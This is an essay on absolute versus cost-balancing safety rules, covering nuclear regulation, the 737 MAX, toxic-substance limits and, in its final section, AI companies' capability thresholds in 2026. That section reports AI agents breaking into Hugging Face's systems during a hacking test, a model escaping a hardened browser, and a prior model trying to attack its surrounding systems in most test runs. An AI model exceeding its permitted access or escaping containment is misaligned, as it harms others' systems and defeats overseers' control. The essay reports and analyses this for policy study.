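Changing a deadline attracts less attention than changing a rule. In early 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles on top of the reactor vessel at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would pour out of the reactor. In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants of the same general type to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could wait.

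FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling stop, at the end of March 2002. The NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the deadline. After FirstEnergy offered more information and an earlier stop, the staff dropped the order and agreed to a shutdown on 16 February.

In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole beside it. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick and not designed to hold pressure, still contained the reactor's water. The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC about the state of the vessel head.

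The corrosion had gone on for years, so the hole already existed on 31 December, and the extension let the plant run with it for about seven more weeks. The way the NRC reached the decision is more troubling. Its inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the decision was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company, and that the agency had come to demand absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this and said the staff had decided on technical grounds. But the GAO, reviewing the case in 2004, found that the staff's risk estimate was too low yet still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

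If the inspector general was right, the NRC staff considered cost in a decision about adequate protection fourteen years after the D.C. Circuit said that they must not. They could do so without changing the standard, by accepting that the evidence did not yet prove the plant unsafe, although the law requires assurance that a plant is safe. An applicant for a new licence whose evidence was equally uncertain would have had to wait.

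### The crew-alerting deadline

Congress itself publicly moved the other deadline. Pilots in both MAX crashes had faced several alarms at once, with little help in deciding which mattered. Most modern airliners have a central display that ranks alerts and guides the crew through them, but the 737, first certified in 1967, does not. In 2014 the FAA excused the MAX from part of its alerting rules. Its policy for new versions of old designs lets a manufacturer avoid some newer requirements if meeting them would be impractical, and the Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had put the cost of full compliance at more than $10 billion. Through this policy, cost affected which standards the MAX had to meet.

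In December 2020 Congress responded to the crashes with a law reforming aircraft certification. One section barred the FAA from certifying any large airliner without a modern alerting system after 27 December 2022. Boeing had expected its last two MAX models, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, to be approved by then, but they weren't. It asked for an extension, warned that it might cancel the MAX 10, and argued that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits match. The American Airlines pilots' union and relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed an extension.

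Congress granted the relief in a spending bill that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline passed. The ban no longer applied to aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law. In return, Congress required every MAX to have a calculated third reading of the aircraft's angle, to check the two sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines must fit them to existing aircraft within three years of that certification.

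The bargain was better than a plain extension because its conditions also cover the MAX 8 and MAX 9 aircraft already carrying passengers, which the original deadline would not have affected. But the time allowed for the retrofit starts only when the FAA certifies the MAX 10, so any delay to that aircraft also postpones the safety improvements to the others.

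## What absolute rules cost and what they prevent

Congress relaxed the 737 MAX deadline after Boeing warned it might cancel an aircraft. Critics of absolute rules think agencies foresee this kind of trouble and regulate as little as possible to avoid it.

### Do strict laws slow regulators down?

Mendeloff (1981) argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* that American agencies were controlling a few toxic substances too tightly, and that this was partly why they left most of the others alone. He used estimates that OSHA's arsenic limit cost $20.2 million for each cancer death it averted, the benzene limit $18.9 million, and the asbestos limit less than $200,000. Because the last bit of exposure is usually the most expensive to remove, he wanted more standards, but looser ones. Suppose five chemicals each kill 100 workers a decade, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. Cutting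 exposure to one of them by 95 per cent would prevent 95 deaths, while cutting exposure to all five by half would prevent 250, possibly for less money.

Mendeloff thought strict limits slowed OSHA down because firms that face a very expensive limit will sue, so the agency needs years to gather enough evidence to win. The only major OSHA health rule that industry had not challenged in court was the 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, which was less strict than the lowest feasible level. He also thought strict rules were politically tolerable only while they were rare. People who would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 cancers would probably balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same.

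The law professor John Dwyer put more of the blame on legislators. In a 1990 article, *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation*, he called the hazardous-pollutant section of the Clean Air Act "more symbolic than functional". He argued that Congress takes credit for promising to remove a risk but leaves the agency with a command it can't sensibly carry out, so the agency stalls.

The best evidence for both men is how few standards the EPA set under that section. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) contrasts them with the more than 100 that Congress demanded in 1990. But the 1990 law also made standards easier to set and took the choice of pollutants away from the EPA, so strictness may not have been the only obstacle. In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, Graham blames the old law for letting the EPA choose whether to list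 a pollutant but requiring strict, rapid action once it did, which meant the EPA could avoid that duty by not listing pollutants. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* gives a similar explanation.

Regulation has also been slow under laws that let agencies weigh costs, which suggests that strictness is not the main cause of delay. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, one such law, covered some 55,000 chemicals already on sale. When Mendeloff wrote, the EPA had made rules for three of them or their close relatives. In 1989 the agency banned most asbestos products, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991, partly because it disagreed with the EPA's cost-benefit analysis. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) notes in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that the EPA did not ban a single substance under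 that part of the Act over the next ten years. It began to issue bans again only after 2016, when Congress told it to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

OSHA once came close to testing Mendeloff's remedy. In 1989 it set or tightened limits for 376 workplace chemicals in a single rule, mostly by adopting limits that other expert bodies had recommended. Industry groups challenged some limits as too strict, and unions challenged others as too lax. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 376 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each chemical separately. The GAO reported in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and blamed procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the amount of evidence that courts demand. Sant'Ambrogio (2012) also attributes delay to dysfunction within agencies and capture by the industries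 they regulate.

Mendeloff admitted that his evidence was much weaker than his logic. He was probably right that a strict duty discourages an agency from regulating when it can choose whether to start. But the burden of proving each risk seems to have delayed regulators at least as much, including under laws that allowed them to balance costs against benefits.

### What a year of life costs

Strict rules may also use money that would save more lives elsewhere. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 American measures that reduce the risk of early death, from vaccinations to bans on asbestos products. They divided each measure's cost, minus any savings, by the years of life it would save. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of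 life saved.

| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
| --- | --- |
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, a dollar spent on medicine buys nearly 150 times as much life as a dollar spent on toxic substances. In a second study, which covered 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most effective measures would save 60,200 more lives a year. Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, called the shortfall "statistical murder".

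Heinzerling checked the sources behind the numbers. The second study included 90 environmental measures, of which the EPA had put only 11 into effect. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the first study were controls on toxic substances that no agency had adopted. Some measures appeared more than once because different analysts had studied them. Controlling arsenic from glass plants cost $2.3 million per year of life saved in one entry and $51 million in another. The NCPA, a free-market think tank, published a popular version of the research that used radiation controls at phosphorus plants as an example of waste, at $5.4 million per year of life. Heinzerling found five entries for those controls in the second study.

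Tengs answered that experts believed some firms used such controls without any rule requiring them. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, pointed out that Tengs still had not explained which controls these were or why the experts thought so. This criticism weakens the 60,200 figure most, because money that is not being spent cannot be moved. Even on the study's own figures, more than half of the gain came from medicine, and moving money within the EPA's programmes would have produced less than 2 per cent of it.

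Heinzerling had already criticized an earlier, equally popular table. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, listed 44 federal rules with costs from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved. Heinzerling's *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998) showed that many of the costliest rules had never taken effect, often because the agency itself had decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Morrall had also reduced the agencies' estimates of benefits, and under the original estimates all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved.

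Much of the difference came from discounting, which counts a future benefit as smaller than the same benefit today. Morrall estimated that OSHA's arsenic rule would save 11.7 lives a year, then reduced this to about 0.35 by discounting it at 10 per cent a year for the time before the deaths would have happened. That reduction corresponds to a delay of roughly 37 years. At the 1.5 per cent rate that HSE uses in Britain, the same delay would leave 6.7 lives, so the choice of rate alone can change the cost per life nineteenfold.

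Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, defends discounting on the grounds that money grows. If $40 million would save ten lives now, but would grow to nearly $80 million after seven years at 10 per cent, waiting could save more people. Heinzerling replies that this fails if the cost of saving a life rises as fast as the money grows, and that nobody can prevent a cancer thirty years from now by waiting until then to clean up the workplace. Both points are good, but they are stronger arguments against a 10 per cent rate than against discounting altogether.

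Her criticism does not explain all the variation between rules. Arsenic and asbestos both cause cancers that appear decades later, so discounting shrinks the benefits of controlling either by a similar proportion. Yet Mendeloff's figures for the two differ by more than a hundredfold. Some strict rules did cost far more per life saved than others, but the famous tables don't show how many more lives the money would otherwise have saved, because a company that escapes an expensive rule has no duty to spend the savings on other ways of saving lives, such as vaccines.

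### When removing one risk adds another

The Delaney Clause could block a new pesticide that was safer than the one already in use, and critics cited this as a flaw. *Modernize our Food Safety Laws*, Holt's pamphlet for the American Council on Science and Health, a group critical of chemical scares, used this argument to call for repeal. Most of the evidence came from calculations, such as the National Research Council's 1987 estimates for fungicides, but researchers have measured the effect directly in Japan.

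After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's other reactors closed for inspection one by one, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel and raised their prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares regions with very different price rises. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28 per cent of the population. The same rate across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths.

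For comparison, Neidell and colleagues cite about 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the damaged plant and a projected 130 from radiation. They conclude that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did. The abstract of the published version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, is more cautious. It describes a previously unexplored health benefit of nuclear power and omits the comparison with deaths from the accident.

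The shutdown should be judged against the accidents it might have prevented, not against Fukushima, which had already happened. At about 1,360 deaths per accident, the shutdown would have saved lives only if Japan could otherwise have expected more than three accidents like Fukushima in those four years. It had had one in 45 years of commercial nuclear power. A worse accident near a large city could have killed many more people, and counting only deaths leaves out the loss of homes and land. However, the study's count of deaths from the shutdown includes only those caused by higher prices, not those caused by smoke from the extra fossil fuel.

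The extrapolation from 21 large cities to the whole country could be far off without changing the conclusion. A more useful objection is that the government could have kept heating bills down for old or poor people by subsidising their electricity in winter, and saved some of their lives without restarting a reactor.

In 2002, the law professors Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued more broadly that analysts eagerly look for the harmful side effects of safety rules and neglect the helpful ones. The power plant rule in *Michigan v. EPA* is a good example, since nearly all its estimated benefits came from reducing particles that the rule did not target. A fair test has to count both kinds of side effect, but an absolute rule that covers one hazard doesn't let regulators count either.

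### What goes wrong with balancing

Balancing depends on forecasts, and the firms that would have to pay often supply them. In 1974, when OSHA proposed a strict limit on vinyl chloride, an industry consultant predicted that the limit could close the industry, at a cost of $65 billion or more. The firms met it within a few years for roughly a quarter of a billion dollars. In 1995 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed this and several other OSHA rules. It found that textile mills had met the cotton dust limit for less than a third of the cost OSHA had predicted, partly because they bought modern machinery that was faster and cleaner.

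The most careful comparison of predicted and actual costs only partly supports industry's critics. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, economists at Resources for the Future, studied 28 rules. The cost forecasts, mostly from government agencies, were too high for 14 of them and too low for 3. But for EPA and OSHA rules, the predicted cost of removing each unit of pollution was too low about as often as it was too high. Forecasts of total cost were too high because the rules removed less pollution than the agencies expected, so the agencies had probably overestimated the benefits too. The forecasts of cost per unit were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where firms found cheaper methods than expected.

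Estimates of the total burden of regulation have had other faults. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, Heinzerling criticized a study that the US Small Business Administration published in 2010 for including the cost of rules that agencies or courts had already withdrawn, and for relying on a manufacturers' estimate from 1974 for the cost of workplace safety.

Benefits are even harder to estimate, and analysts tend to count what they can measure. Cancer is relatively easy to measure, because an animal either develops a tumour or doesn't. Heinzerling points out that most cost-benefit studies of toxic substances therefore leave out nerve damage, infertility and harm to wildlife. The EPA's $4 million to $6 million estimate for the benefits of cutting mercury from power plants counted only the avoided IQ loss in children whose mothers ate freshwater fish caught by their household.

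Regulators also need evidence that companies may have but prefer not to share. By early 1973, American chemical firms knew of confidential Italian research showing that low doses of vinyl chloride caused cancer in rats, and they had agreed with European manufacturers to keep it secret. Regulators learned how serious the danger was in January 1974, after B. F. Goodrich reported rare liver cancers among its workers. Without that evidence, no method of weighing costs and benefits would have given the right answer in 1973. Secrecy can also defeat the Delaney Clause, but regulators applying it at least do not have to estimate the size of the risk once one good study has come out.

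### Putting a price on lives

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Heinzerling made the fullest case against pricing lives in their 2004 book *Priceless*. Agencies usually derive the price from wages. If workers get an extra $600 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, 10,000 such workers together receive $6 million for one expected death. Analysts call this figure the value of a statistical life. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that workers often don't know the risk or have little choice of job. They also reject using the pay someone accepts for a risk to value a death that a polluter imposes on a stranger. They want governments to judge on moral grounds how urgent a danger is, and then do what is feasible about it.

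Sunstein, whose books on regulation are the best-known defence of cost-benefit analysis, says the figure describes what people will pay to avoid a small risk, not the price of a life. If you would pay $600 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, a rule that forces you to pay $2,000 makes you worse off, especially if you are poor. He also thinks the method corrects people's tendency to fear vivid dangers and forget the risks that come with avoiding them. Regulators who refuse to put a price on a life still imply one through the limits they set. OSHA never said that a worker's life was worth $20.2 million, but its arsenic limit implied that somebody should pay about that much to save one.

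Sunstein concedes that his argument is strongest when a rule protects the people who pay for it, as with safer drinking water. It is much weaker when a factory's customers save money while its neighbours breathe the fumes, as in most pollution disputes. He has also acknowledged that cost-benefit figures sometimes do little to show whether a rule is worthwhile. For the EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water, he found that reasonable assumptions put the annual benefits anywhere between $10 million and $1.2 billion, compared with annual costs of about $200 million.

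Supporters and critics of cost-benefit balancing both cite the removal of lead from petrol as evidence for their side. In 1985 the EPA's cost-benefit analysis showed such large benefits that the Reagan administration, though generally hostile to regulation, cut the permitted lead by about 90 per cent. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued in 2005 that the same kind of analysis would have rejected the first limits in the early 1970s, when researchers knew much less about what lead did to children. Both claims can be true. Balancing worked well once strong evidence was available, but some of that evidence came from the earlier decision to set limits without waiting for it, which let researchers see lead levels in people's blood fall as lead in petrol fell.

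In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham argues that cost-benefit analysis, despite its reputation for blocking rules, can also advance them. In 2001, for example, his White House office used it to press the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fat. The example is a fair defence of the method, but it also shows how much the method's effect depends on who runs the office.

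### When a rule that is often wrong beats judgement

Defenders of absolute rules can accept that a wise and impartial official would do better by judging case by case. They argue for precommitment, which means binding yourself now because you expect to choose badly later. The usual illustration is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A legislature may likewise prefer to take a choice away from officials if it expects industry or the public to pressure them.

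There is some evidence of such pressure. The NRC's inspector general thought that a company's finances had influenced the Davis-Besse extension. According to *Judicial Review of Discount Rates Used in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998), agencies used widely different discount rates, sometimes across a single agency's own rules, and generally didn't explain why. An official who wants a cancer rule to look too expensive can largely achieve that by choosing a high rate.

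In an invented example, 100 additives have caused cancer in animals. Ten would harm people and ninety would not, but nobody can tell for certain which are which. Banning a harmless additive loses 1 unit of benefit, and allowing a harmful one does 20 units of damage.

| Who decides | Harmful additives allowed | Harmless additives banned | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute ban | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90 |
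| Careful official | 2 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 49 |
| Official under pressure | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 122 |
| Ban with exemptions for 30 per cent of additives, chosen without regard to harm | 3 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 123 |

The ban wrongly prohibits ninety additives out of a hundred and still does better than the official under pressure. If the official continues to wrongly ban nine harmless additives, the ban does better once he approves five or more of the harmful ones.

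Officials still face pressure after Congress passes an absolute rule. They may respond by granting exemptions or changing definitions, as the FDA did with impurities. If they grant exemptions carelessly, the public bears the costs of the ban without getting much of the protection.

The precommitment argument also needs a particular kind of hazard. Suppose a harmful additive does only 5 units of damage. Allowing all hundred then costs 50, which is already better than banning them all at 90, and any official who does better than guesswork will beat the ban. In general, if q is the share of cases that are harmful, H the damage from allowing one and B the loss from banning a harmless one, a total ban can beat a biased official who does no worse than guesswork only if

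q × H > (1 − q) × B.

Congress thought food dyes had almost no benefit, so a ban made sense even if few dyes were dangerous. Saccharin had a large benefit, at least to the people who used it, and Congress suspended the 1977 ban within months.

This argument does not require the fixed rule to be strict. In the nuclear industry, Fingleton's taskforce and the NRC think that inspectors and operators err towards too much caution, so too many harmless things are banned. A fixed limit that nobody could tighten without a public decision would protect against that bias in the same way.

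Precommitment also assumes that the people who write the rule judge better than those who will apply it. Odysseus knew where the Sirens were, but the House committee that added the Delaney Clause at the last minute could not have known what chemists would be able to detect thirty years later. A rule written in such conditions needs some way to allow changes or exceptions. Flemming left that power with Congress, where changes are slow and public, but this didn't guarantee sensible changes. Holt describes how, after *Les v. Reilly*, the EPA decided that it had to apply the clause to pesticide residues in dried hops, which nobody eats. Brewers argued that the food was beer, in which the residues are heavily diluted, but failed to persuade the agency. Congress then ordered the EPA to classify dried hops as a raw crop, which put them outside the clause and left the rule unchanged for everyone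 else.

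## AI capability thresholds as pass-fail rules, and what happened when models reached them

Since 2023, several companies that train the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or keep training. The rules are a form of precommitment. The companies wrote them before any model was that capable, so that they would not be choosing a limit when a finished product was ready to release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached some of the limits their companies had set.

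### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example of capability thresholds. It tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. An ability is "High" if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

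A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI runs automated tests on a model and compares the results with scores set in advance. It tests a version that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Experts may then investigate by hand. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and it can override the scores if, for example, it thinks a test was unreliable.

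A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. The same group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice. The rule is pass-fail in form, but like the American test of adequate protection for nuclear reactors, it sets no number for deciding what passes. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

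*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three possible bases for a threshold: the computing power used in training, risk and capability. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so the paper recommends using it only to pick out models for closer examination. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is a better guide than computing power and easier to test than risk, and the companies have mostly chosen it.

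### What the companies promise if a rival goes ahead

Under its strictest promise, which covers Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

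The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends, for example, that a developer whose AI can automate AI research should be able to argue convincingly that even a powerful state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own.

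Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will match their standard. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it has no duty to do so.

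Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was much closer to an absolute rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times.

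| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided triggers more testing, and no longer stricter safeguards automatically |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop weapons |
| May 2025 | Security at the next safety level need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pledge to pause |
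| April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" refers to the abilities of AI overall, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Anthropic will not count its AI research threshold as crossed while overall progress is steady, even if AI tools are making it much faster than it would otherwise be |

Not all of these changes loosened the policy, and Anthropic published its reasons each time. It said of the May 2025 change that the danger at that level came mainly from many people misusing a model, not from an employee stealing it. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first had to apply that level of security, to Claude Opus 4.

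Before the February 2026 change, Anthropic faced a different difficulty, which was showing that a model had not crossed a threshold. Once a model crossed a threshold for AI research, the old policy required Anthropic to produce a written case about the risk of that model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, without the pledge.

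According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to tying the company to the mast, an image that defenders of precommitment use to argue for binding rules. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

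Anthropic argued in the policy that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on the newest models. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Critics dispute whether the old promise was ever as firm as it sounded. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that Anthropic clearly presented the promise as unconditional, and could have said if it depended on what other companies did. The October 2024 version did contain a footnote that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. But an exception that the company might use is different from a general policy of not promising, and readers who trusted the headline commitment had some reason to feel misled.

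Anthropic's argument about rivals is good, and it reveals a weakness in the case for precommitment. Unlike a legislature that binds the FDA, and with it every food company at once, a company that binds itself leaves its competitors free. If they are worse on safety, its promise may do harm. But the argument would be easier to accept if Anthropic had kept an unconditional duty to stop at some higher level of danger, where no commercial lead could justify continuing.

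### Anthropic meets its own threshold

The revised policy was also tested nine months later. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

The policy supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make it three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, for example by raising a year's gain from threefold back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with a year without them, but overall progress would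 be steady.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it did so in a filing for its stock market listing, based on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. This is consistent with the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that the model itself had not met the threshold. Anthropic had warned in an earlier filing that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

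This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept revising the definition so that it would never apply. But the finding did not oblige the company to stop. OpenAI had released a powerful new model two months earlier, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have had clear evidence that nobody else was close. On a literal reading, the finding also did not trigger the policy's requirement for outside review, which applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold.

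Anthropic slowed down anyway. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned a six-week lag until January and would extend it if the company's progress did not satisfy him. He also moved dozens of employees to safety work and said more than 100 others would follow. Supporters of flexible rules can fairly cite this as a case where judgement produced caution that no rule required, though the slowdown lasts only as long as Amodei wants it to.

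### OpenAI and the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was then developing a stronger model, Astra, which was not involved. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It continued developing Astra but paused work that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

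Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. Of the precautions, monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

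On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives strong evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from more recently disclosed ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened web browser and take control of the underlying computer.

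OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed its Critical status in *Safety overview* (2026). The company limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to defenders of computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

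Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends mostly on when the promise began to apply. Its framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, but only extreme caution and extra safeguards when a model is forecast to reach it. For 25 days OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical and continued some development. By the day it formally found that Astra was Critical, it also considered the safeguards good enough, so the halt requirement as written never had to take effect.

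OpenAI's promise to specify a Critical standard is harder to check. The September announcement names the two dangers that the safeguards must cover, malicious users and a model that acts without permission, and reports test results for both. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol tried in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Despite these large improvements, about 1 in 12 of the hacking requests still got past Astra's refusals, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement what rate would have been too high. It relies on other layers, such as filters and monitoring, to catch the rest.

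OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting it, and the September announcement used the old definition. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed.

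OpenAI probably complied with the wording, and it certainly took the threshold seriously enough to lose time and money. It acted before it had proof of danger, unlike the NRC with the cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse. But the absolute part of the rule depended on the date of a finding that OpenAI controlled.

The company has since relied more on judgement at each step. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it describes safety cases, like those that nuclear operators write, and a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and then to release. It also says it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

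### What the law requires

Lawmakers built on the companies' own documents, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

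The law does not set a threshold or forbid any release, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore takes a greater risk by breaking a promise than by not making one. Anthropic says in its policy that it meets laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally.

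If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to satisfy the Californian law, the attorney general could ask whether "halt further development" has its plain meaning. No court has considered such a question.

New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the prohibition with duties to publish and report, largely following California's law. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

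The original bar was not a zero-risk standard, because "unreasonable" suggests comparing risks with benefits, as it long did in the Toxic Substances Control Act. But the bar would have let the state argue that a model was too dangerous even if its developer had followed all of its own rules.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers it would accept. It must leave a margin for error and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The code contains a pass-fail rule, but the company sets the pass mark and must justify it to the European Commission, which can fine developers that break the Act.

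These laws leave the safety judgement to the AI developer, somewhat as American food law leaves it to the maker of an ingredient that experts generally recognise as safe. The AI laws are better in one respect, because they require the developer to publish how it makes that judgement.

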